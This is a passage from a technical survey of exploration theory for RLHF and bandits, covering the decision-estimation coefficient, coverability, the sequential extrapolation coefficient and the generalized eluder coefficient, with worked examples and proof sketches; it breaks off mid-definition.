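The opponent may now use only models that the learner's decisions barely distinguish from the reference model. The reference model can be any average of models in the class, and it is added to the class before the game is solved. Up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has expected regret of at least T · dec^c_ε with ε = √(1/T) on some model. A refined version of E2D achieves T · dec^c_ε with ε = √(log|𝓜|/T). For K arms, dec^c_ε is of order ε√K, so the two bounds are again of order √(KT) and √(KT log|𝓜|).

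The upper and lower bounds differ only by the estimation error, and neither is always tight. For K arms, the lower bound has the correct order. For linear rewards on a ball in d dimensions, the true rate is d√T, which matches the upper bound, while the DEC lower bound is only √(dT). The gap could be wide for a language model. If one simply counts the possible weight settings, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has a log class size of about 11 billion, so the two bounds would differ by a factor of about 100,000.

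The DEC is therefore close to necessary as well as sufficient. If it stays large as γ grows, every algorithm has high regret on some model in the class, whereas a large eluder dimension has no such consequence. Foster, Kakade and colleagues also prove a cruder statement without the gap. As long as the estimation error grows more slowly than some power of T below 1, regret can do the same if and only if the DEC falls at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. (They assumed a convex class, and the 2023 results make that assumption unnecessary.)

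These results still concern the worst model in a class. For rewards given by a single ReLU unit, the DEC, too, yields a lower bound on regret that is exponential in the dimension.

### Arms that reveal the answer

A simple noiseless bandit shows how a class can have a large eluder dimension and a small DEC. One of its 1,024 ordinary arms gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Ten further arms encode the index of the best arm in binary, where the k-th arm gives a reward of 0.1 if the k-th digit is 1, and 0 otherwise.

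Restricted to the ordinary arms, the models form the class with one function per input, without the zero function, so the eluder dimension is at least 1,023 at any scale below 1. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence, so it is this large even though a sequence that started with the revealing arms would end after ten steps.

An optimistic learner never pulls a revealing arm, because its reward is at most 0.1 and some ordinary arm might still give 1. It tries the ordinary arms one by one and pulls about 512 wrong arms on average. A learner that starts with the ten revealing arms can identify the best arm after ten pulls, with a total regret of at most 10.

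E2D finds the revealing arms without any special instruction. Suppose the estimate gives no ordinary arm more than a 1/2 chance of being the best, and let p be uniform over the revealing arms. Every model in the class then has an expected squared Hellinger distance of at least 1/20 from the estimate. Since regret is at most 1, the value of the game is at most 1 − γ/20, which is 0 or less once γ is at least 20. If the estimate instead gives one ordinary arm a chance above 1/2, the learner pulls that arm. Either it is the best arm and regret is zero, or its reward of 0 differs enough from the estimate to make the value negative.

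The DEC is therefore 0 at γ = 20, and the bound on average regret is 20 · log 1,024, or about 139, for any number of rounds. With 20 revealing arms and about a million ordinary ones, the same calculation gives a bound of about 555, while the optimistic learner pulls about 524,000 wrong arms on average.

The detour does little harm in this example, but in others it does enough that regret becomes the wrong measure. In *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, first released in 2022, Chen, Mei and Bai (2024) study a class they call bandits with revealing actions. Regret in this class must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, until T is exponentially large in the number of digits. A guarantee that goes through regret therefore needs about 1/ε³ rounds to find a decision within ε of the best, whereas a learner that may explore with one distribution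 and return another can do this in about 1/ε² rounds.

In one version of the decision-estimation coefficient, the learner chooses two distributions, one for the regret term and one for the information term. This version suits RLHF when only the final model matters and poor responses during training do no harm.

### The relation to the eluder dimension

Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that a small eluder dimension implies a small DEC. Chen, Mei and Bai make the connection through what they call the decoupling dimension. For single decisions, it takes the form

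dim(F, γ) = max_ν { γ · E_{(f,a)∼ν}[ f(a) ] − γ² · E_{f∼ν} E_{a∼ν}[ f(a)² ] }.

Here F contains the error functions f_M − f_M̄, one for each model M, and ν is a joint distribution over error functions and decisions. The first expectation draws f and a jointly from ν, so a can be the decision on which f has the largest error. The second draws them independently, so it measures the error of f on decisions paired with other functions. If the dimension is small, a model that is accurate on the decisions paired with other models must also be fairly accurate on its own, which is again the transfer from old responses to new ones.

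When the decoupling dimension is at most d, the DEC is of order (d + 1)/γ. A class with a small eluder dimension also has a small decoupling dimension, so up to logarithms an eluder dimension of d_E gives a DEC of order d_E/γ and regret of order √(d_E · T · log|𝓜|). A small DEC is a weaker condition than a small eluder dimension, since the bandit with revealing arms has a small DEC but a large eluder dimension.

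### Preference feedback

Chen, Mei and Bai extend the DEC to comparisons. A decision is now a pair of policies (π₁, π₂), each of which writes one response, and the outcome consists of both responses and the labeller's choice. Each model M includes a comparison function, and C_M(π, π′) is the resulting probability that a response from π beats one from π′. The function need not come from a Bradley-Terry model. The shortfall of a distribution p over pairs is

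S_M(p) = max_{π⋆} E_{(π₁,π₂)∼p}[ C_M(π⋆, π₁) + C_M(π⋆, π₂) − 1 ],

which is how far the win rates of the best fixed opponent exceed one half, added over the two policies. This definition also works for cyclic preferences: if A, B and C each always beat the next in a cycle, two policies that give the three answers equally often have a shortfall of zero. The preference-based DEC is

pbdec_γ(𝓜, μ) = min_p max_M { S_M(p) − γ · E_{(π₁,π₂)∼p} E_{M̄∼μ}[ D²(M(π₁,π₂), M̄(π₁,π₂)) ] }.

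The reference model is now a random draw from a distribution μ over the class. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all models. In each round it solves the game for the current weights, draws a pair of policies and asks for one comparison. It then multiplies each model's weight by the square root of the likelihood that the model gave to the outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall is at most

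T · pbdec_γ + 10γ · log(|𝓜|/δ),

where pbdec_γ is the largest value over all μ. If this coefficient is of order d/γ, the total shortfall is of order √(d · T · log|𝓜|), the same rate as with observed rewards.

They also prove a lower bound of (T/3) · pbdec_γ, but with γ of order T log T. If the coefficient is d/γ, this bound is roughly d/log T, which does not grow with T. The evidence that the coefficient is necessary is therefore weaker for preferences than for rewards.

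In general, the algorithm must estimate both the process that generates responses and the comparison function. For a language model, only the comparison function is unknown, so the general bound simplifies to 12(d_C + 1)/γ, where d_C is the decoupling dimension of the class of comparison functions.

This bound does not reduce the difficulty with large networks. Calculating its value requires bounding d_C through the eluder dimension or another property, such as coverability. A separate theorem bounds the preference-based DEC by twice the ordinary DEC, at scale γ/2, of a problem in which the learner is rewarded for beating a known opponent. Like the reward interface of Wang, Liu and Jin, this result implies that preference feedback adds little difficulty by itself.

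### The cost of solving the game

To run E2D on a language model, a developer would have to keep a weight for every setting of the network's parameters, or an equivalent average. The developer would also have to search all reward models for the one that maximizes regret minus information under each candidate distribution over pairs of policies, then find the distribution that makes this maximum smallest. Foster, Kakade and colleagues claim efficiency only for problems where this minimax game can be solved efficiently. They do allow approximate solutions. Any distribution p with a proven upper limit on the value of the game gives a regret bound with that limit in place of the DEC. Such a p is easy to find for K arms, but their general method includes no procedure for finding one for a large network.

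Xie and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as an example of work on exploration methods that are powerful but computationally intractable in general reinforcement learning. Their 2024 algorithm uses optimism instead, which they implement as one extra term in the DPO loss. Using optimism rather than E2D may sacrifice little in the cases that theory can handle. Chen, Mei and Bai reanalyse two optimistic algorithms, one based on posterior sampling and one on maximum likelihood, and obtain guarantees similar to E2D's under conditions close to those they use to bound the DEC. E2D has a clear advantage in problems like the bandit with revealing arms, where the most informative decisions look unattractive under every model that fits the data.

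## 2022: coverability and the sequential extrapolation coefficient

The eluder dimension is the length of the worst sequence of inputs, whether or not any policy would produce it. In RLHF, the inputs come from a fixed distribution of prompts and from the policies in Π. If those policies mostly write the same responses, few of a new policy's responses will reveal new errors in the model. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) measured this overlap with a coefficient called coverability. They also introduced the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC), which is small whenever coverability or the eluder dimension is small.

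### Concentrability and coverability

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Whether a model that fits the data is also accurate for a new policy depends on how often that policy's responses occur in the data. For data from a distribution μ, concentrability is the largest ratio

C_conc(μ) = max_{π,x,y} π(y|x) / μ(y|x),

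taken over all policies in Π, all prompts and all responses. If it equals 5, a model's mean squared error under any policy in the class is at most 5 times its mean squared error on the data. A standard offline method, fitted Q-iteration, then finds a near-optimal policy from a number of samples that is polynomial in C_conc(μ), the log class size, the number of steps and 1/ε. In RLHF, the obvious choice for μ is the reference policy, and the ratio is then huge if some policy in the class favours a response that π_ref almost never writes.

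An online learner has no such dataset. Xie and colleagues asked whether it helps if a good data distribution merely exists, even though the learner doesn't know it. Coverability is the smallest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

C_cov = min_μ max_{π,x,y} ρ(x) π(y|x) / μ(x,y).

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, and μ can be any distribution over prompt-response pairs. For tasks with several steps, the definition applies to the state-action pairs at each step, and C_cov is the largest value over the steps.

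### Coverability as a sum

The minimum over all distributions has a closed form. For one-step response generation,

C_cov = E_{x∼ρ}[ Σ_y max_π π(y|x) ].

The coverability coefficient is the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, averaged over prompts. The two-step proof uses M(x,y) = ρ(x) max_π π(y|x) and its sum S over all prompt-response pairs.

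1. If some μ achieves a ratio of C, then M(x,y) ≤ C · μ(x,y) for every pair. Adding up over all pairs gives S ≤ C, so no distribution does better than S.
2. The distribution μ = M/S achieves S, because ρ(x)π(y|x) is never more than M(x,y), which equals S · μ(x,y).

In the three-response example, suppose the class contains the uniform reference policy, the optimal policy and the rival's policy, which answers C 84 per cent of the time. The highest probabilities across these policies are 0.333 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.844 for C, which sum to a coverability of 1.51. The best data distribution gives C a probability of 0.56 and the other two 0.22 each. Concentrability against the reference policy is 0.844/0.333 = 2.53.

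The sum implies that coverability is at least 1 and at most the number of responses or the number of policies, whichever is smaller. In the million-response haystack, with one policy for each possible location of the good response, coverability is one million.

These limits do not depend on the number of prompts. Xie and colleagues prove a more general version for tasks with several steps. Even when the learner sees raw pixels that include background noise its actions cannot influence, coverability is at most the number of hidden states the actions can influence, multiplied by the number of actions.

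### The GOLF algorithm and its regret bound

The positive result concerns an existing algorithm, GOLF, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021). It is an optimistic algorithm for tasks with H steps in which the learner observes numerical rewards. (A version of the SEC for preferences followed in 2023.) The class F contains value functions. A value function f predicts, for each step h, state x and action a, the total reward f_h(x,a) still to come if the learner takes a and acts optimally afterwards. Its Bellman error is

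f_h(x,a) − R_h(x,a) − E[ max_{a′} f_{h+1}(x′,a′) ],

where R_h is the reward for the step and x′ is the next state. The Bellman error measures how far the prediction for one step disagrees with the reward plus the prediction for the next step. For the true value function it is zero everywhere.

Each round of GOLF has three steps:

1. Among the value functions that still fit the data, choose the one that predicts the highest total reward from the start.
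2. Run the policy that takes the best action according to this function at every step, and record what happens.
3. Recompute the set of functions that fit. A function stays if, at every step, its squared error in predicting the reward plus its own next value is within a tolerance b of the smallest error that any function in the class achieves.

The theorem assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the class is complete, meaning that for every f in the class, the function R_h(x,a) + E[max_{a′} f_{h+1}(x′,a′)] is also in the class. Completeness is stronger than realizability. When a whole response counts as one action, however, there is no next step, so the Bellman error is f(x,y) − r(x,y) and completeness reduces to realizability.

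Under these assumptions, with a tolerance of order log(TH|F|/δ), the regret of GOLF is with probability at least 1 − δ at most of order

H · √( C_cov · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T ).

This is the familiar √(d · T · log|F|), with coverability as d. Xie and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that GOLF never uses or estimates the covering distribution. In general, no algorithm can improve the dependence on coverability. For bandits with prompts and a fixed set of K unrelated responses, coverability can be as high as K, and the bound then matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

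### The potential argument

The proof is easiest to follow for one-step responses. Let z be a prompt-response pair, d_t(z) its probability in round t, and D_t(z) the sum of its probabilities in all earlier rounds. M(z) is again the highest probability that any policy gives z. Let e_t(z), which lies between −1 and 1, be the error on z of the model chosen in round t.

By optimism, regret is at most the sum of d_t(z)e_t(z) over all rounds and pairs. The data guarantee, with high probability, that the errors on earlier rounds satisfy Σ_z D_t(z)e_t(z)² ≤ B in every round, where B is of the same order as b. This bound does not limit e_t(z) for a pair z that no earlier policy could have produced. Xie and colleagues therefore give every pair a burn-in period, which lasts until D_t(z) reaches M(z).

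The total probability of z over the burn-in rounds is at most 2M(z), because the running total stays below M(z) until the last round, which adds at most M(z). Since errors are at most 1, burn-in adds at most 2 Σ_z M(z) = 2C_cov to the regret. This bound also covers any pairs that never leave burn-in.

The errors after burn-in take a few more steps:

1. Multiply and divide d_t(z)e_t(z) by √D_t(z) and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The sum is then at most √P · √Q, where P is the sum of d_t(z)²/D_t(z) after burn-in and Q is the sum of D_t(z)e_t(z)².
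2. Q is at most B · T, by the guarantee from the data.
3. In P, replace one factor d_t(z) with the larger M(z). After burn-in, D_t(z) is at least M(z), so it is also at least half of D_t(z) + M(z). Hence P is at most 2 Σ_z M(z) Σ_t d_t(z)/(D_t(z) + M(z)).
4. Each term u of the inner sum lies between 0 and 1, so u ≤ 2 log(1 + u). Since 1 + u equals (D_{t+1}(z) + M(z))/(D_t(z) + M(z)), the logarithms telescope. After T rounds, D is at most T · M(z), so the inner sum is at most 2 log(1 + T).
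5. The M(z) add up to C_cov, so P is at most 4 · C_cov · log(1 + T).

Altogether,

regret ≤ 2C_cov + 2√( C_cov · log(1 + T) · B · T ).

The argument resembles the elliptical potential argument for linear functions, but uses one number per pair instead of a matrix. It doesn't depend on the shape of the reward models, which enter only through log|F|, a part of B. An exponentially large eluder dimension, such as that of a single ReLU unit with a bias, therefore doesn't matter if coverability is small.

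The argument needs squared errors because they are never negative, so their total over old data limits the error on each pair separately. Average errors can cancel, with overestimates on some responses offsetting underestimates on others. Algorithms based on average errors need only realizability, and Xie and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability are enough for tasks with several steps.

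### Coverage conditions that are too weak

Some offline methods can succeed without full concentrability, using data that cover only the optimal policy. The corresponding online condition, that some distribution covers the optimal policy, always holds, because the optimal policy's own response distribution does so. The resulting coefficient would be 1 even for the haystack, so it cannot bound how much exploration is needed.

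Another offline condition requires the data to cover only the errors that functions in the class can make. The total squared Bellman error under any policy must be at most C times the total under the data. Xie and colleagues prove that this condition is also too weak for online learning. In their counterexample, the learner descends a binary tree by going left or right at each of H steps, and only one action at one leaf earns a reward of 1. At each step, the class has one function for each pair of state and action, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. Every wrong value function has a Bellman error of 1 somewhere on the path to the reward. Data from that path would be enough to rule out all of them, with C at most H. But an online learner isn't given the path, and any algorithm needs a number of attempts exponential in H to find it.

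### Many prompts with two responses each

Coverability can be small when the eluder dimension is large, and vice versa. As an example of the first case, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely prompts with two possible responses each. All rewards are zero except at one unknown prompt, where the first response earns either 1/2 or −1/2. The class has 20,000 reward models, one for each choice of prompt and sign.

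Coverability is at most 2 for any policies, because each prompt has only two responses. The eluder dimension is 10,000 at any scale below 1. For each prompt, two models differ by 1 on its first response and agree everywhere else, so no amount of data on other prompts can tell those two models apart.

After T = 100,000 rounds, the expression √(d · T · log|F|) is about 99,500 with the eluder dimension as d, which makes it almost useless as a bound on regret. With d = 2 it is about 1,400, or about 4,800 with the extra factor √(log T). The true regret is at most about 5, since the special prompt comes up about ten times and each mistake adds 1/2 to the regret. The eluder dimension counts a surprise at every prompt in full, although each prompt appears on average only once in 10,000 rounds.

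### A thousand responses on a circle

The opposite case is one prompt with 1,000 responses spaced evenly on the unit circle. The feature vector φ(y) of each response is its position, and the reward is ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ for an unknown unit vector θ. Since the rewards are linear in two coordinates, the eluder dimension is about 2 up to a logarithm. At scale 0.01, the elliptical potential argument gives a limit of at most 69 inputs, which would be the same for a million responses.

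Coverability depends on how sharply the policies concentrate. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy for direction θ gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β). This probability is highest when θ points in the same direction as φ(y). By symmetry, the maximum is the same for all responses, so coverability is 1,000 times this maximum.

| KL weight β | Coverability |
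|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 79 |
| 0.0001 | 251 |
| 0.00001 | 782 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 |

As β shrinks, coverability at first grows like √(2π/β), then levels off at 1,000 once each policy puts nearly all its probability on a single response. The policies then have almost no responses in common, even though the learner could infer a great deal about all 1,000 rewards from a few comparisons. Xie and colleagues likewise note in their 2024 paper on exploratory preference optimization that KL regularization alone does not meaningfully control coverability when β is small.

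### The Bellman eluder dimension

The example with 10,000 prompts suggests a repair for the eluder dimension, which is to average errors over prompts and responses before looking for surprises. The Bellman eluder dimension, from the paper that introduced GOLF, does this. For one-step responses, it is the length of the longest sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … and error functions e₁, e₂, … for which

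|E_{π_t}[e_t]| > ε_t and √( Σ_{i<t} (E_{π_i}[e_t])² ) ≤ ε_t

in every round t, with each ε_t at least ε. An error function is the difference between a model in the class and the true reward. For several steps, Bellman errors take its place. In the example with 10,000 prompts, no average error exceeds 1/10,000, so the dimension is 0 at any scale of 1/10,000 or more.

But averaging allows errors to cancel. For any d, Xie and colleagues construct a two-step problem with two actions and d value functions. Its coverability is at most 6, but its Bellman eluder dimension is at least d − 1 at every scale up to 1/2.

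A one-step example shows how the Bellman eluder dimension can be large when coverability is small. Let the prompt x be a string of ten fair coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1, and let the response y be 1 or −1. The true reward is always 1/2. For each of the 1,024 subsets of the tosses, let χ(x) be the product of the tosses in the subset, and include a wrong model that predicts a reward of (1 + y · χ(x))/2. The best policy under this model chooses y = χ(x), and the model overestimates that policy's reward by 1/2. Under the best policy of any other wrong model, the model's error is 1/2 on half of the prompts and −1/2 on the other half, so it averages to zero. The Bellman eluder dimension is therefore at least 1,024 at any scale below 1/2, while coverability is at most 2.

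A learner that uses only average errors has to run each of these policies to rule out the corresponding model. Xie and colleagues prove that OLIVE, an older algorithm of this kind, needs at least order d attempts in their two-step example. GOLF avoids this search by using squared errors. Every wrong model has a squared error of 1/4 on every response, so GOLF gathers evidence against all 1,024 of them in every round.

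The dimension also depends on which distributions may appear in the sequence, as *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) makes explicit in its definition. If the sequence uses single prompt-response pairs instead of whole policies, the coin-toss example has dimension 1, but the example with 10,000 prompts goes back to 10,000. Neither choice always keeps the dimension small. Suppose the coin-toss class also includes, for each of its 1,024 prompts, a model that is wrong about only one response to that prompt. Its dimension is then at least 1,024 with either choice, although its coverability is still at most 2.

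One could keep whole policies and replace the squared averages over past rounds with average squares. Xie and colleagues show that this version has the wrong dependence on scale. Take T = 1,000,000 rounds and two problems:

- In the first, a single prompt has 100 responses. The best one succeeds with probability 0.51 and the others with probability 0.50.
- In the second, a rare prompt appears in 1 per cent of rounds and has 100 responses, exactly one of which earns a reward of 1. Nothing depends on the response in the other 99 per cent, and every policy gives the same one there.

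The squared version of the dimension is about 100 for both problems at scales just below 0.01. But every algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000, on some instance of the first problem, while GOLF's regret on the second is of order √T up to logarithms. Coverability in the second problem is 0.99 + 0.01 · 100 = 1.99.

A model that is wrong about one response has an average error of 0.01 in both problems when the policy gives that response. The mean squared error is 0.0001 in the first problem but 0.01 in the second, where an error of 1 occurs in one round out of 100. Evidence against the wrong model therefore builds up 100 times faster in the second problem. The dimension does not reflect this difference because it depends only on whether an error is above a threshold.

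### The sequential extrapolation coefficient

The SEC replaces the threshold with a ratio. For one-step responses it is

SEC(T) = max Σ_{t=1}^{T} (E_{π_t}[e_t])² / max{ 1, Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[e_t²] },

where the outer maximum is over all sequences of T policies and T error functions. The numerator is the squared average error on the new policy's responses. The denominator is the same function's squared error added up over all earlier policies. The SEC is large if, round after round, some model is nearly right about the old responses and still wrong about the new ones.

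In the problem with success rates of 0.51 and 0.50, a sequence that gives each of the 99 inferior responses 10,000 times in a row has a sum of about 99. In the problem with the rare prompt, the same kind of sequence has a sum of about 5.6. In the coin-toss example, the SEC over 1,024 rounds is 6.7.

The regret bound follows almost at once. Optimism limits regret to the sum of the average errors E_{π_t}[e_t]. Multiply and divide each one by the square root of its denominator, then apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. One factor is at most √SEC(T), and the other is of order √(b · T) because GOLF keeps only functions that fit the past. Xie and colleagues thus obtain, for H steps, a regret of at most order

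H · √( SEC(T) · T · log(TH|F|/δ) ).

Small coverability implies a small SEC, by the potential argument. Split each average error into the part from pairs still in burn-in and the part from the remaining pairs. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so the two parts can be bounded separately. The burn-in part of the numerator is at most the probability of being in burn-in, which adds up to at most 2C_cov over all rounds. For the remaining pairs, Cauchy-Schwarz within each round cancels the denominator and leaves the sum P, which is at most 4 · C_cov · log(1 + T). The result is

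SEC(T) ≤ 4C_cov + 8 · C_cov · log(1 + T).

A small Bellman eluder dimension also implies a small SEC. The proof reuses the grouping argument of Russo and Van Roy. If the ratio in a round exceeds w, the new policy can be dependent on at most 1/w disjoint groups of earlier policies, so at most about dim/w rounds have a ratio above w, where dim is the Bellman eluder dimension. The k-th largest ratio is therefore of order dim/k, and since the sum of 1/k over T rounds is about log T,

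SEC(T) is at most of order (ε²T + dim(ε)) · log T

for every ε. Choosing ε = 1/√T reduces the first term to 1.

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) points out that the ordinary eluder dimension gives a similar bound. One way to show this is to draw a single prompt and response from each policy in the sequence. The grouping argument then bounds the sum of ratios for the drawn pairs by the eluder dimension times log T, up to a constant. By Jensen's inequality, the sum with averages is at most twice the expected sum for the draws.

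Both worked examples have a small SEC, one because its coverability is 2 and the other because it has two linear coordinates. Mixing them gives a problem in which only the SEC is small. Half of the prompts in the mixture come from the set of 10,000, and the other half are the prompt with 1,000 responses on a circle. The eluder dimension is at least 10,000, and coverability approaches (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501 as β goes to 0. But errors on the two kinds of prompt do not overlap, so the SEC is at most twice the sum of the two separate SECs, which grows only logarithmically with T. A small SEC is therefore a weaker condition than either small coverability or a small eluder dimension.

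The SEC improves on the squared version of the Bellman eluder dimension by at most a factor that depends on the scale ε. In a sequence that counts towards that dimension, the past squared error stays below 1 and each new squared error exceeds ε². Every round then adds at least ε² to the SEC, so the dimension is at most SEC(T)/ε², provided the dimension does not exceed T. In the rare-prompt problem, however, the scale-dependent factor is the difference between regret of order √T and a bound of order T^(2/3).

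### The price of generality

Coverability is an explicit sum for a given policy class, and the eluder dimension for linear rewards is roughly the number of features. The SEC is a maximum over sequences of T policies and T error functions, and it has no such formula. The error functions depend on the unknown true reward, and the SEC's value also changes with T.

In practice, theorists bound the SEC through simpler quantities. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) combines offline data with online learning. It restricts the SEC to one part of the state-action space and bounds it there through a modified coverability coefficient. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) bounds a variant of the SEC through the eluder dimension in one setting and through separate calculations in three others. The SEC's greater generality therefore helps mainly with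 problems that combine several kinds of structure, such as the mixture of the two worked examples.

GOLF is also no easier to run on a language model than the earlier optimistic methods, because it has to search the same kind of confidence set.

Xie and colleagues note that coverability also bounds the DEC. But Estimation-to-Decisions requires a class 𝓜 of complete models, including the transitions between states, and its regret depends on log|𝓜| instead of log|F|. This matters less for a language model, because the transitions are known.

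A large SEC does not show that a problem is hard, either. A learner can solve the bandit with 1,024 ordinary arms and ten revealing ones in ten pulls, but GOLF's candidate policies pull only ordinary arms. A sequence of these policies can pull each of the 1,023 wrong arms once, with each pull paired with the model that predicts a reward of 1 for that arm. Each model is correct about all earlier pulls and off by 1 on the new one, so the SEC over 1,023 rounds is at least 1,023.

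## 2022 to early 2024: generalized eluder coefficients and iterative preference learning

The SEC is large for the bandit with revealing arms because it measures new errors on the same policies that collect the old data. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) separated data collection from evaluation in *GEC*. Their generalized eluder coefficient (GEC) also allows different measures of a model's error on old data. By early 2024, two algorithms for iterative RLHF each made a similar separation, using one policy to obtain high reward and another to obtain informative comparisons.

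### The definition, term by term

A hypothesis f is either a complete model of the environment or a value function. It predicts a best achievable value V_f and comes with a policy π_f that would achieve this value if f were right. Write V(π_f) for the value that π_f really achieves. For tasks with H steps, the GEC at scale ε is the smallest d for which every sequence of T hypotheses satisfies

Σ_t [ V_{f_t} − V(π_{f_t}) ] ≤ √( d · Σ_h Σ_t Σ_{s<t} E_{s,h}[ ℓ(f_t, ξ_h) ] ) + 2√(dHT) + εHT.

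The left side is the prediction error, the amount by which each hypothesis overestimates the value of its own policy. Under optimism, this error is at least as large as the regret.

The sum under the root is the training error. In round t it measures how badly f_t fits the data from all earlier rounds. E_{s,h} averages over data ξ_h that an exploration policy collected in round s for step h, and this policy may differ from π_{f_s}. The analyst chooses the loss ℓ to suit the problem. Zhong and colleagues use the squared Bellman error for value functions and the squared Hellinger distance between predicted and true outcomes for complete models. (A version for preference feedback followed in 2025.)

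The last two terms are the burn-in cost. The first round has no earlier data, so the training error is zero even if the hypothesis is badly wrong, and the inequality could fail without these terms. Setting ε = 1/(HT) reduces the last term to 1.

In the million-response haystack, suppose each policy always gives the response that its model rates highest, and the sequence includes every wrong model once. Each model's prediction for its own response is off by 1, but its predictions for all earlier responses are correct, so the training error is zero. With ε = 0, only the burn-in term 2√(dT) is left to cover a total error of 999,999 over 999,999 rounds, which requires a d of about 250,000.

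The free choice of exploration policy matters in the bandit with 1,024 ordinary arms and ten revealing ones. Suppose the exploration policy pulls a revealing arm at random, and error is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, which Zhong and colleagues halve so that it runs from 0 to 1. Every wrong model errs on at least one revealing arm, so each past round adds at least 0.1 to its training error. After T rounds of wrong models, the total training error is at least 0.05 · T(T − 1). With d = 20, the square root of d times this total is at least √(T(T − 1)). Adding the burn-in term brings the bound above T, the largest possible prediction error. The GEC is therefore at most 20, while the SEC over 1,023 rounds is at least 1,023.

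But someone has to know to pull the revealing arms. The GEC is defined for a class together with a loss and an exploration rule, and a poor choice of loss or rule makes it large. Zhong and colleagues also count regret only for the policies π_{f_t}, so their regret excludes rewards lost while exploring.

### The regret bound and the classes it covers

Suppose an optimistic algorithm keeps the training error at most b at every step of every round. Then the sum under the root is at most bHT, and regret is at most √(dbHT) plus the burn-in term. For a class F of value functions, GOLF achieves this with b of order log|F|, up to logarithmic factors in T.

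Zhong and colleagues replace the optimistic search through a confidence set with sampling. Their algorithm samples a hypothesis, favouring those that fit the past data and predict a high value. For a finite class, its regret is of order √(d · H · T · log|F|). The preference for high values comes from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which showed that posterior sampling needs it to achieve the best worst-case regret. Sampling avoids the minimax game of Estimation-to-Decisions, but drawing a whole network from the required distribution is still infeasible, so Zhong and colleagues suggest gradient-based sampling or ensembles as approximations.

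They then bound the GEC for most of the classes that theorists already knew how to learn:

| Known condition | Data collection | Bound on the GEC |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman eluder dimension d_Q | the learner's own policies | 2 · d_Q · H · log T |
| Variant of the same dimension, d_V | own policies with one random action | 2 · d_V · A · H · log T |
| Bilinear class with information gain g | the learner's own policies | 2g |
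| Witness rank d_W | the learner's own policies | 4 · d_W · H · log(1 + T/(εκ²)) / κ² |

Here A is the number of actions and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. In a bilinear class, the average error of a hypothesis under a policy is the inner product of a vector for the hypothesis and a vector for the policy. The information gain g is the logarithm of the determinant in the elliptical potential argument. The witness rank is the number of coordinates in a similar factorization for transition models. Neither the Bellman eluder dimension nor the bilinear class includes the other, so a bound that covers both was new. Zhong and colleagues also cover many problems in which the learner observes only part of the state.

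The factor A in the second row makes that bound useless for language models. A is the vocabulary size if actions are tokens, and the number of possible responses if actions are whole responses. The bounds in the other rows are useful only when the policy class has the structure they require.

### One inequality or a sum of ratios

The SEC adds up a ratio of new to old error for each round, while the GEC compares two totals. Going from the SEC to the GEC takes one step. For one-step responses, let e_t be the average error in round t and S_t the squared error of the same function over earlier policies. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

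Σ_t e_t ≤ √( SEC(T) · Σ_t max{1, S_t} ) ≤ √( SEC(T) · Σ_t S_t ) + √( SEC(T) · T ).

The last term fits within the burn-in cost, so the GEC with squared-error loss is at most SEC(T). Small coverability therefore also implies a small GEC, although Zhong and colleagues do not consider coverability.

The GEC can be smaller than the SEC because it pairs each hypothesis with its own policy, whereas the SEC allows any pairing of policies and error functions. The GEC also counts only overestimates, since underestimates reduce the left side of its defining inequality.

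A closer relative of the SEC is the eluder coefficient, which Tong Zhang defined in a 2023 textbook and which Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, use in their analysis. It is the smallest d such that, for all sequences of inputs x_t and functions f_t,

Σ_t |f_t(x_t) − f⋆(x_t)| ≤ √( d · Σ_t ( λ + Σ_{s<t} (f_t(x_s) − f⋆(x_s))² ) ),

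where f⋆ is the true function. The constant λ > 0 does the job of the burn-in cost. In their 2024 paper, Xie and colleagues call this coefficient equivalent to the SEC for one-step problems.

The equivalence holds up to logarithmic factors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz step above, a bound on the sum of ratios also bounds the eluder coefficient. The other direction uses λ = 1 and assumes that errors are at most 1.

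1. Sort the rounds into groups within which 1 plus the past squared error varies by at most a factor of 2. About log₂ T groups are enough.
2. In one group, keep only the N rounds whose ratio is at least w, and delete all other rounds. Deleting rounds can only reduce the past errors of those that remain.
3. If v is the lowest value of 1 plus the past squared error in the group, the new errors add up to at least N√(wv). The eluder coefficient limits them to √(d · N · 2v), so N is at most 2d/w.
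4. Over all groups, at most about 2d · log₂ T / w rounds have a ratio of at least w. The k-th largest ratio is therefore of order d · log T / k, and the ratios add up to order d · log² T.

The argument assumes that d also works for sequences shorter than T. It uses single inputs instead of policies, and averaging over a policy's responses increases the sum by at most a constant factor.

### The decoupling coefficient

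The 2021 paper on Feel-Good Thompson Sampling also introduced the decoupling coefficient. In Thompson sampling, the action depends on the model drawn from the posterior. The coefficient bounds the average error of models on their own actions in terms of their squared error on the actions of other models, drawn independently from the same posterior in the same round. The decoupling dimension of Chen, Mei and Bai uses the same comparison.

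Dann and colleagues adapted it in 2021 to compare new rounds with old ones. For one step, and for a fixed μ > 0, their online decoupling coefficient is the smallest K with

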